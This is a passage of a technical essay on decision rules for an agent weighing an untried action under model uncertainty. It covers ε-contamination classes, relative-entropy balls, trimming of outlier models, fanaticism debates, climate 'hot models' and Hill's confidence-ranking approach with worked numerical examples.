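With ε = 0.001, the agent accepts the action in case 1 and refuses it in case 2, as does an agent that averages over all five models. If Q is model E, which has a posterior weight of 0.001, the mixture is exactly that average, so the first agent never takes an action that averaging would reject. It is slightly more cautious than the averaging agent because the worst Q makes harm certain, while the probability of harm is only 0.9 under E.

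A thousand contrived models that predict harm have no more effect than one, since any mixture of them is just another Q. Adding a model to the agent's list can't create a new veto, because the class already includes every possible Q.

In return, the agent gives up part of the safety guarantee. An action it takes is sure to beat the default only if the true model is one of the mixtures or is more favourable to the action than they are. With ε = 0.001, the mixtures give harm probabilities between about 0.00008 and 0.00108. Models B, C and D are within this range, and A is below it. E would be one of the mixtures only if ε were about 0.9, so the guarantee does not hold if E is true.

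Contamination caps the probability of a rogue model but not its influence, because the agent multiplies ε by the size of the loss. With ε = 0.001, the agent refuses the action in the worked example once L exceeds about 9,200. Lowering ε raises this threshold but does not remove it. Even if an action gains 10 and is completely harmless under P, a possible loss of 10 million is enough to block it when ε is one in a million. If losses are unbounded, the lower expectation is minus infinity for every ε above zero, which fully restores the single-model veto.

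Wang and Dobriban's formula for the worst expected loss with a conformal set has the same form, but η replaces ε and the worst model in the set replaces P. Both formulas require a value for the worst possible loss.

### What new evidence does to ε

The weights in the worked example are posterior weights, so an ε of 0.001 there is a share that already takes the evidence into account. If the designer sets ε before the evidence arrives, Bayes' rule changes it to

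ε′ = εm_Q / ((1 − ε)m_P + εm_Q),

where m_P and m_Q are the probabilities that P and Q gave to the evidence.

A copy-until-E model used as Q predicts the same evidence as P until E happens, so its share stays at ε until then. But a Q that gave the evidence a higher probability than P did gains share. Suppose ε starts at 0.001, and the evidence had probability 0.01 under P and 1 under Q. Q's share rises to about 0.09, far above the break-even share in both cases. In case 1, a Q that gave the evidence ten times the probability P did is enough to block the action, if the action's value under P stays the same.

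A long record can shift most of a mixture's weight from P to Q even if nothing in the record seems unusual. Suppose the agent has seen ten tosses of a coin that is fair according to P. P gave the exact sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, as it would any other. Because Q can be anything, one possible Q gave this sequence a probability of 1 and also predicts disaster if the agent acts. If ε started at 0.001, this Q now has 51 percent of the weight. After 20 tosses, a Q that gave the whole sequence a probability of 1 would have 99.9 percent. An agent that lets Q be anything and updates every mixture by Bayes' rule therefore soon behaves almost as it would under unanimity.

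The agent can avoid this by updating only P and then mixing in a fresh share ε of Q before each decision. But the chance that an unknown alternative governs at least one step then grows with the length of the plan. With ε = 0.001, it reaches 63 percent over 1,000 steps.

An agent that plans ahead can also regret an earlier choice after learning something new, an inconsistency that Bastianello and colleagues found with maxmin. Kato, Nishimura and Ozaki (2019), in *Sequential ε-Contamination with Learning*, develop rectangular ε-contamination, which allows the agent to learn and keeps its decisions consistent over time.

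### Restricting the alternatives

The classical remedy is to restrict Q. Berger and Berliner required the mixture to have a single peak in the same place as the reference prior. The mixture can have fatter tails than the reference but can't concentrate weight on a distant value. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out how far the posterior mean, variance and probabilities can vary when Q itself has a single peak.

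In Sivaganesan's example, a statistician takes one reading of an unknown quantity, with a standard error of 1. The reference prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and ε is 0.1. For each possible reading, the statistician finds the interval that contains the quantity with 95 percent probability under the reference prior alone. The table shows how far that probability can vary across the class. The first range for each reading is Sivaganesan's, and the second follows from Bayes' rule if Q can be any distribution.

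| Reading | Mixture must keep its single peak | Q can be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 to 95.1% | 86 to 96% |
| 3 | 86.1 to 96.3% | 55 to 97% |

A reading of 1 is unremarkable under this prior, and with the restriction, doubts about the prior barely change the answer. A reading of 3 is more surprising. Without the restriction, the best-fitting Q puts all its weight on the value 3, which raises Q's share from 10 to 46 percent. The restriction rules out that Q, but the range is still much wider than for a reading of 1.

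The same restriction would reverse the agent's decision in case 2 of the worked example. Suppose the designer replaces models A to D with a smooth curve over possible harm probabilities, with a single peak near zero. If the mixture must keep that single peak, the worst Q spreads its weight evenly between 0 and 1, for an average harm probability of about one half. With ε = 0.001, the action's lower expectation rises from −6.28 to about 1.2, so the agent accepts it.

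The agent accepts because the restriction excludes model E, whose harm probability of 0.9 would form a second peak. A single peak may be reasonable for a quantity such as a person's height, but dangers often come in two distinct forms. An old dam either has a hidden crack or doesn't, so sensible beliefs about its chance of failing may have one peak near 0 and another near 1. In the dam's case, the restriction would exclude the correct model along with the contrived one.

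Moreno, Martinez and Cano consider other restricted classes, in which Q must assign the same probabilities as the reference model P to certain sets of values. If Q must keep P's upper limit of 1 percent on the probability of harm, that probability is 1 percent under the worst Q, and the action in case 2 is worth about 8.6. This restriction is safe only if the designer is right to trust P's limit.

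### Relative-entropy balls

Economists often build the neighbourhood from a measure of distance instead. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is the sum, over all outcomes x, of

Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)).

The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is the average amount by which an observation favours Q over P if Q is true, measured by the logarithm of Q's probability for the observation divided by P's. A relative-entropy ball around P contains every Q for which this average is at most some radius, κ.

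In the worked example, the action breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.0099 in case 1 and 0.00067 in case 2. Models with these probabilities have relative entropies of 0.037 and 0.00079, so an agent with a radius between those two values accepts the action in case 1 and refuses it in case 2. Model E has a relative entropy of 8.1, so only a far larger ball would include it.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, also describe a version that replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. For each model, the agent takes the expected payoff, adds ξ times the model's relative entropy with respect to P, and looks for the lowest total. The model with the lowest total is P with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(−payoff/ξ) and then rescaled. Bad outcomes therefore gain probability, and they gain more when ξ is smaller. Hansen and Sargent use this penalty for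 doubts about how much weight each model deserves, and a second penalty for doubts about whether the models are sound.

Contamination classes and relative-entropy balls differ in how they treat outcomes that have probability 0 under P. Suppose the reference is model A alone, which gives harm a probability of 0. A contamination class still includes models that give harm a probability of up to ε. Every model in a relative-entropy ball gives harm a probability of 0, however large the radius, because any positive probability would make the relative entropy infinite. An agent using the ball would therefore accept the action at any stakes. A far-fetched loss that P rules out can't restore the veto, but the agent also has no protection if that loss is in fact possible.

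### Models that a test could not tell apart

The agent still needs to choose a radius. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose basing it on how easily a statistical test could distinguish the alternatives from the reference. Their decision maker worries about models that "available time series data cannot readily dispose of".

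The test compares P with one alternative, Q. A statistician considers them equally likely beforehand and picks whichever gave the data the higher probability. The detection error is the average of the chance of picking Q when P is true and the chance of picking P when Q is true. It is 50 percent if the two models make identical predictions about the data, and falls towards zero as evidence that distinguishes them builds up.

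Suppose a trader's daily profit varies with a standard deviation of 10. The reference model says that its mean is 1, and the alternative says 0. For a steady difference of this kind, Anderson and colleagues use a bound on the detection error after N days,

½ exp(−Nd²/8),

where d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, here 0.1. The bound is 44 percent after 100 days and 2 percent after 2,500. The actual errors are about 31 and 0.6 percent. A decision maker with 100 days of data should therefore take the gloomier model seriously, while one with 2,500 days has good reason to drop it.

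Anderson and colleagues apply the method to investors. An investor who distrusts the reference model demands a higher return for holding risky assets, and the detection error indicates whether the distrust needed to explain actual returns is reasonable. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* derives a similar link between the radius and the two error probabilities of an imagined test.

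An agent could use the method to choose the size of its model set. Suppose it keeps every model whose detection error is at least 10 percent. In the worked example, it could exclude the break-even model after about 170 trials of the action in case 1 and about 5,500 in case 2, and it would then accept the action. It could exclude E after a single trial, because the test would confuse E with P only 5 percent of the time.

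But the agent has never tried the action. If E is a copy of the reference with an added clause about this action, the detection error is 50 percent however much other data the agent has. The agent therefore keeps E, along with the copy in which the action is certain to cause harm. For an untried action, choosing models by detection error has the same result as keeping every model consistent with the data. A designer could choose the radius from errors on familiar tasks and assume that the reference is equally reliable on the new one, but tests on the familiar tasks cannot check that assumption.

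The investors in Anderson and colleagues' paper face a milder version of this problem. They do receive evidence that would settle their doubts, but so slowly that they treat the doubts as permanent and never revise the reference model.

### What justifies a value of ε

Nishimura and Ozaki give axioms for an agent that ranks actions by their lower expectation over a contamination class. They add two conditions to a standard list, and ε appears in both.

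The first condition compares an action with a lottery that gives the action's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. The agent must like the lottery at least as much as the action. In case 1 with ε = 0.001, the lottery is worth 8.99, so an agent that valued the action at 9.5 would violate the condition. An agent that uses the lower expectation values the action at 8.90, so it satisfies the condition.

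For the second condition, the agent names a payoff for each action that makes it indifferent between the action and a lottery giving this payoff with probability 1 − ε and the action's worst outcome with probability ε. In case 1 the payoff is 9.91, the action's value under P. The condition requires these payoffs to behave like ordinary expected values. For example, the payoff for an even mix of two actions must lie halfway between the two actions' payoffs. If ε is 0, the axioms reduce to those of standard expected-utility theory.

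The axioms show what a commitment to some ε involves, but they give no reason to choose 0.001 over 0.1. Hansen and Sargent make a similar point about preferences that penalise departures from a reference model. The axioms behind those preferences don't determine how to measure the penalty.

The choice of ε depends on what the designer wants Q to represent. If Q stands for models that the agent has dropped, ε can equal their combined posterior weight. An agent that keeps the top models by the β-rule would set ε to 1 − β and use the average of the retained models as P. The average over all the models, retained and dropped, is then one of the mixtures, so the agent never takes an action that full averaging would reject. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the posterior weights and doesn't cover models that nobody listed.

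If Q stands for errors of any kind in the reference, the designer can bound ε by looking at how often similar references have failed. After n past cases without a failure, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that ε is below the break-even share would take about 305 past cases without a failure for case 1, and about 5,150 for case 2. As with conformal sets, someone has to establish the truth in each past case, and the new case has to resemble the old ones.

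A designer can also avoid choosing an exact value of ε. Sivaganesan describes the usual practice in Bayesian statistics: calculate how much the answer varies across the class, and treat a small range as no cause for concern. For a yes-or-no decision, the designer only needs to compare the plausible values of ε with ε*. Suppose the designer's estimates run from 0.0001 to 0.005. The agent can accept the action in case 1, because ε* is 0.0098, which is above the whole range. In case 2, ε* is 0.00058, which is inside the range, so the designer has to narrow the estimate or leave the agent with the default.

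## Trimming outlier models and losing warnings of catastrophe

A designer can also end a veto by deleting the model behind it. Statisticians often trim extreme readings before averaging, and some sports drop each competitor's highest and lowest marks so that one eccentric judge can't decide the result. Under the unanimity rule, trimming both ends can allow more actions but never fewer. Removing the most pessimistic model may lift a veto, while removing the most optimistic one changes nothing because it never blocks an action that another model allows.

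### Grounds for dropping a model

A designer might drop a model because it fits the data badly, is far from the other models, or gives an extreme evaluation of the action.

Poor fit to the data is the soundest reason to remove a model, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on what the model predicts about the untried action. The α and β cut-offs remove models partly for this reason. But poor fit can't justify removing a contrived model whose predictions match a sound model's up to the point where the agent takes the untried action.

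Dropping a model because its verdict is extreme is circular, since the agent discards the warning for being a warning. Suppose the agent ignores whichever model gives the proposed action the lowest value, and model E is the true one. The agent then drops E whenever E alone predicts harm, and consults E only when another model gives the action an even lower value.

Whether it is more neutral to trim models by their distance from the others depends on what the designer measures. If E is a copy of A with an added clause, it is an outlier only on the untried action, where its harm probability is 1,800 times D's. Trimming E for its distance on that action amounts to dropping it because it assigns a high probability to harm. A model can also be far from the rest because it includes something they leave out, such as the crack in the reservoir's dam.

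### The reversal in case 2

Model E has 0.1 percent of the posterior weight but contributes 0.0009 of the average harm probability of 0.00098, or 91 percent. In case 2, an agent that drops E and requires unanimity among A to D therefore accepts an action that an agent averaging over all five models refuses.

Unanimity was supposed to make the agent more cautious than averaging, and trimming has made it less cautious. An action that passes unanimity is certain to pass averaging only if both rules use the same models. When every retained model approves, averaging over the full set still refuses if

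dropped weight × loss under the dropped models > retained weight × gain under the retained models,

where the loss and the gain are average expected values. In case 2, the left side is 0.001 × 13,499, or 13.5, and the right side is 0.999 × 8.73, or 8.7. In case 1, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 9.9, so trimming only brings the unanimity rule into line with averaging.

A cap on the dropped weight therefore protects the agent only if the possible loss is also limited. With the gain from case 2 and 0.1 percent of the weight dropped, the reversal occurs once the dropped models predict an average loss above about 8,700. If the agent drops 1 percent, the threshold falls to about 860.

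### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A designer might still defend dropping E by arguing that nobody can act on every remote possibility. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a warning of a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed it would cause a big enough disaster, and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That reply doesn't settle what to do when the claimed probabilities are tiny.

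Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

The philosopher Bradley Monton responds to such cases in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because always maximising expected utility will, in some situations, very probably leave them needlessly poor and close to death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains that Monton named this policy "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff. Monton also points out that people live only once, and too briefly to expect very unlikely bets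 to pay off.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) takes the other side. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. He accepts that this is deeply counterintuitive but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

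Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who argues that any decision rule must allow some margin of error because people can't calculate with unlimited precision. On Smith's view, a probability within that margin of zero may count as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off for ignoring probabilities would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below the cut-off, they may also ignore those below twice the cut-off, then three times, and eventually every probability.

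Wilkinson thinks Monton's point about short lives is somewhat persuasive for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because many people's decisions affect the state of the world. The same reply applies to an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose it faces 10,000 unrelated choices like case 2, and its weights are accurate. If it accepts every time, it gains about 100,000 in total but loses about 148,000 across roughly ten disasters.

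Wilkinson's first positive argument is a series of small trades. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the probability by another millionth of its value also seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enough. After enough such trades, an arbitrarily small chance of saving a vast number of lives comes out better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some point no number of lives, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson concedes that this may seem easy to accept, and he goes on to offer other arguments.

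Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, extend the problem to bad outcomes, which matter more for a safety rule. Suppose an agent ignores any harm with a probability below 1 in 1,000. In case 2, the overall probability of harm is 0.00098, so the agent accepts the action, and would do so even if L were 15 billion. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists several problems with excluding improbable states. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same probability. It also refuses every bet on an excluded state, so it would pay nothing to insure against the loss.

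According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position in which people who distrust fanaticism should adopt incomplete preferences, which need not rank a long shot against a safe option. Under Bewley's rule, an agent with such preferences would keep its default, so it would still refuse.

Even a designer who sides with Monton has little reason to drop E. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a probability that people are tempted to disregard, and E's weight is far larger, at 0.001. A cut-off at 10⁻²⁰ could remove a contrived model made by adding a long arbitrary clause to another model. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, a 67-bit clause would be long enough, even if the original model had nearly all the weight. Contrived models with shorter clauses would keep their vetoes.

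### The price of discarding scenarios

Engineers have worked out what trimming costs when the scenarios are a random sample of what can happen. In the problem that Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study, a designer draws N independent scenarios, each of which sets a requirement, then discards k of them and finds the best design that meets the rest. The design has d adjustable quantities. Let θ be the highest acceptable probability that the design fails the requirement of a new scenario, and γ the accepted probability that the guarantee itself fails. The guarantee holds if

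C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) θ^i (1 − θ)^(N − i) ≤ γ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The sum is the probability of seeing fewer than k + d failures in N scenarios if each fails with probability θ. The factor in front of it allows for the designer's freedom to choose which scenarios to discard. The theorem also assumes that the requirements are convex (a blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable) and that the final design fails every discarded scenario.

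Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 2,000 data points. They fit a curve through the points and put the narrowest possible strip around it, so each point is a scenario that requires the strip to contain it. The curve has four coefficients and the strip has a width, so d is 5. With γ set to one in 10 billion, they obtain these limits:

| Points discarded | Width of strip | Limit on the probability that a new point falls outside |
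|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten points account for much of the width, and discarding 90 makes the strip about two-thirds narrower. The designer may choose which points to discard because they are the most inconvenient, which is the circular reason described above. The guarantee still holds because the formula allows for that choice. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) proves tighter guarantees for designers who select the samples at random.

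*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) removes the factor in front of the sum when designers discard scenarios in batches by a particular procedure. It also drops the condition that the final design must fail every discarded scenario. For 90 points discarded in batches of five, its formula lowers the limit from 9.7 to about 8.4 percent.

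These theorems limit how often a design fails but not how badly, so a point just outside the strip counts the same as one far away. Suppose an agent is choosing the size of an action, and one of 1,000 random scenarios predicts harm at anything above a tiny size. If the agent discards that scenario, it can act at full size, and Campi and Garatti's formula gives 99 percent confidence that the probability of harm is at most 0.66 percent. That is low enough for case 1, where the action breaks even at about 1 percent, but ten times too high for case 2. The bound is the same in both cases because the formula does not include L. For case 2, the agent would need about 10,000 scenarios, with at most one predicting harm.

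*Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that discarding outliers can correct an overcautious design, but the designer then needs more samples to keep the same limit. In this example, 1,000 scenarios with none discarded would give a limit of 0.46 percent. If the designer discards one, keeping that limit takes about 1,440 scenarios.

The scenarios must also come from the real source of events. An agent that draws models from its own posterior will pick E about once in 1,000 draws. The theorem then gives the added risk of discarding that draw as measured by the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate.

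### The hot climate models

Climate scientists have had to decide what to do with a group of outlier models. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research centres around the world run their models on common scenarios. Some models in its sixth phase, CMIP6, were much "hotter" than their predecessors. Their equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, was above 5°C in 18 percent of the models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 27 percent were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions two proposed causes, stronger warming effects from clouds and changes in how the models represent airborne particles.

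Other evidence counted against the hot models. They reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age gave inaccurate simulations of it. A 2020 review combined historical records, evidence about ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and estimated climate sensitivity at between 2.2 and 4.9°C with 90 percent confidence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to mostly average its projections across models, counting each model equally ("model democracy"). This gave related models too much influence, but the results roughly matched other evidence. In its sixth assessment report, published in 2021, the IPCC stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible, as Lange (2022) notes in *Too Hot To Be True*. It combined three studies that weighted models by their agreement with past temperatures, then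 added a simple climate model tuned to the best estimates of climate sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the emissions scenario.

The same IPCC report also described low-likelihood storylines in which the world warms by more than the assessed range, and treated them as part of assessing risk.

The IPCC's adjusted projections covered little beyond global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the raw models. In *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged them to follow the IPCC in weighing models against other evidence. Their article for Carbon Brief describes two methods. One, for researchers interested in likely outcomes, is to keep only models with a transient climate response (the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after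 rising by 1 percent a year) between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This discards 40 percent of the models, but the rest closely reproduce the IPCC's projections.

Researchers can instead keep every model and study the effects of a given level of warming, such as 2°C, using each model's results from the time it reaches that level. A hot model may reach 2°C too early and still give useful information about droughts in a world that warm. This method doesn't show when the world will reach 2°C, so researchers need a separate estimate for that.

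Hausfather and colleagues also recommended keeping the hot models for studies of unlikely disasters. They put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5 percent. They objected that CMIP6 had too many hot models, which pulled up the average. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* similarly defends high-sensitivity simulations as answers to "what if" questions.

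Climate scientists have a stronger case for trimming than a designer has for dropping model E. Their screen selects models by predicted warming, but its limits come from evidence outside the models, and an agent has no such evidence about an untried action. Climate scientists also trimmed the set to estimate likely outcomes but kept the hot models to study danger. An agent could likewise use models A to D to estimate an action's usual benefit and all five to decide whether the action is safe, but E would then keep its veto.

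New evidence has reopened the question of where to trim. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth between 2001 and 2023, looking separately at trends in sunlight and emitted heat. Models with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range. This is evidence against the least sensitive models, but it doesn't confirm the most sensitive ones, because trends varied widely among models with sensitivities of 4°C or more.

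Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that estimates based on past temperatures were too low because natural variations temporarily slowed warming. After correcting for this and adding the satellite data, they put the transient response between 1.9 and 2.6°C and find it increasingly hard to exclude the hot models entirely. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, disagree. When they extended the older temperature-based method to include the record heat of 2023 and 2024, their best estimate rose only slightly, to 1.81°C.

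The table shows how three hypothetical models with different transient responses would fare:

| | Range | Model at 1.6°C | Model at 2.3°C | Model at 2.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for likely outcomes | 1.4 to 2.2°C | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| IPCC, 90% range | 1.2 to 2.4°C | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Gyuleva and colleagues, 90% range | 1.9 to 2.6°C | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Boardman and colleagues, 90% range | 1.28 to 2.33°C | Inside | Inside | Outside |

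The screen is narrower partly because it uses the IPCC's 66 percent range. A model at 2.3°C fails the screen but lies inside all three wider ranges. Researchers who set such models aside in 2022 can bring them back, but an agent that drops a model before an irreversible action may not have that chance.

### When the argument may be wrong

If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, several respected estimates of warming shared the same flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that flaws of this kind matter most when an argument implies that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The argument gives only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

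P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even an argument that catastrophe is impossible would leave the risk from a possible flaw in place.

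A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in a risk estimate can mean that the true risk is lower. But when the estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any alternative estimate is higher. This answers the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

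Model E can also be interpreted as the possibility that the reasoning behind models A to D is flawed. If that reasoning is the argument in the formula, with a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw and a 90 percent chance of harm if it is flawed, the overall probability of harm is 0.00098. This is the same as the average over all five models. Dropping E amounts to assuming that the reasoning behind the other four cannot be flawed. The formula also resembles the contamination mixtures of the previous section, but here the designer estimates how likely harm is if the reference is wrong, whereas the contamination rule assumes the worst.

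Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chance of a flaw in the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Suppose the theory behind A to D has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the modelling 99 percent and the calculations 99.9 percent. The argument then has a 98.8 percent chance of being sound. If harm has a 10 percent chance when the argument is flawed, the overall probability of harm is about 0.0013. The action is then worth 8.7 in case 1 but −9.2 in case 2, even though nobody has proposed a specific model like E.

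A designer can reduce this risk by finding a second argument for the action's safety that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1.2 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 7,000. The probability of harm falls to about 0.0001, and the action in case 2 is worth about 8.5. If the second argument relies on the same theory as A to D, a single error can invalidate both, and the risk falls by much less.

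## Letting the stakes decide how many models are consulted

A fixed cut-off drops model E whether the possible loss is 1,000 or 15,000, so in case 2 it permits an action that averaging would rule out. Most theories of decision under uncertainty take the size of the model set as given, as Richard Bradley (2025) complains in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, so they offer no remedy. In the decision theorist Brian Hill's confidence approach, the agent consults more models when it has more to lose.

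In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts' estimates differ, but 1 in 100,000 is a representative upper limit on the chance that the fumes reach the fields, and the governor approves the factory. The next proposal for the site is a crop of genetically modified maize. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer sure enough of the experts' figure to rely on it.

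Hill turns the story into two bets on an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and the advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet pays $10,000 on a blue ball and loses $1 million on a red one. Its expected value is at least $9,989.90 if the advisers are right, but may be as low as −$100 if they are wrong. A large bet multiplies both payoffs, and so the expected value under every model, by 1,000. An agent that always consults the same models must therefore accept both bets or refuse both. Hill thinks it reasonable to accept only the small one.

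### Confidence rankings

The agent arranges its models in a series of sets, each containing the one before. Hill (2018) calls this series a confidence ranking in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*. If a claim holds under every model in a small set but not in a larger one, the agent believes it with limited confidence. Hill compares the sets to circles of scientists. The innermost circle contains leading scientists, and the wider ones take in all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally the whole scientific community. Agreement in the inner circle may be enough for a minor decision, but a major one needs agreement from the whole community.

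A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient matches each level of stakes to a set. Write s for the stakes in a choice between an action f and the default g, and M(s) for the matching set. The agent takes f if and only if

V_m(f) > V_m(g) for every model m in M(s),

where M(s) may grow but never shrinks as s rises. If M(s) is the same at all stakes, this is Bewley's rule.

The idea of grading probability distributions in this way goes back at least to Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. As Weirich explains in *Risk’s Place in Decision Rules*, their agent starts with every distribution that its information does not rule out, and ranks them by the quality and amount of supporting evidence. It ignores any distribution below a threshold of reliability and applies maxmin to the rest. Raising the threshold increases "epistemic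 risk", the risk of excluding the correct distribution. The threshold depends on the agent's attitude to risk in the decision it faces. The cautiousness coefficient models this link formally, which Hill notes Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not do.

### The Consistency axiom

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives axioms for the unanimity version of the rule. Under Bewley's rule, multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount never changes whether the agent can rank two options or how it ranks them. Hill requires only that the agent rank them the same way if it can rank them at both high and low stakes, so it may be able to rank them only when the stakes are low.

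Under the main new axiom, Consistency, an agent that can rank two options at some level of stakes can still rank them at any lower level. An agent that accepts the large bet on the urn must therefore accept the small one, but the reverse does not follow. Hill proves that these two conditions and seven others hold exactly when some confidence ranking, cautiousness coefficient and utility function together produce the agent's preferences.

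Hill shows that no bookmaker can sell an agent following the confidence approach, which changes the models to suit the stakes, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding such losses is a traditional test of rationality, which Bayesians and agents with a fixed set of models also pass. Unlike them, an agent following the confidence approach can vary its price per dollar of prize with the size of the prize. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones. The agent might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a black ball is drawn, but much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1.

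### Case 1 and case 2

Suppose the agent in the worked example measures the stakes by the possible loss, L, and ranks the models by posterior weight. It consults models A to D when L is below 10,000 and all five models otherwise. In case 1 all four models approve, so the agent acts. In case 2 model E vetoes the action, so the agent refuses. An agent that averages over all five models makes the same two decisions.

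The safety guarantee now varies with the stakes. In case 2 it holds if any of the five models is true, but in case 1 it fails if E is true. Even then, the agent can lose at most 10,000 on a single action by ignoring E, because all five models must approve any action that could lose more.

A designer could get the same result with conformal sets by lowering the error level η as the stakes rise. In the earlier example with nine past cases, the agent kept models A to D at η = 0.2 and all five models at η = 0.1. Hill similarly suggests that statistical studies use 90 percent confidence intervals when relatively little is at stake and 99 percent intervals when a lot is.

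### Pricing hurricane insurance

In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) apply the approach to insurers, who buy hurricane forecasts from specialist firms. One of these firms, Risk Management Solutions, uses 13 models based on conflicting assumptions about basic science. In some, the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural cycle that could return. In others, particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, caused those quiet seasons, so these models predict more storms.

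The usual practice is to average the models, giving more weight to those that best reproduce past storms. Roussos and colleagues object that usable records cover at most 120 years, while the British regulator requires insurers to limit their risk of insolvency to once in 200 years. Insurers share this concern, and some multiply the average probability by an arbitrary safety factor.

To show the alternative, Roussos and colleagues invent ten models of the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. An insurer wants to sell a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes. It costs the insurer $5,000 to hold enough capital to cover the contract, so the lowest acceptable price is $5,000 plus $100,000 times the probability of a strike.

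They start with the model that has the best score for accuracy and add the others in order of score. This produces ten nested sets, which they group into three levels of confidence. The insurer uses the smallest set at each level:

| Confidence required | Models consulted | Probability of a strike | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Best one | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium | Best five | 0.68 to 0.76% | $5,760 |
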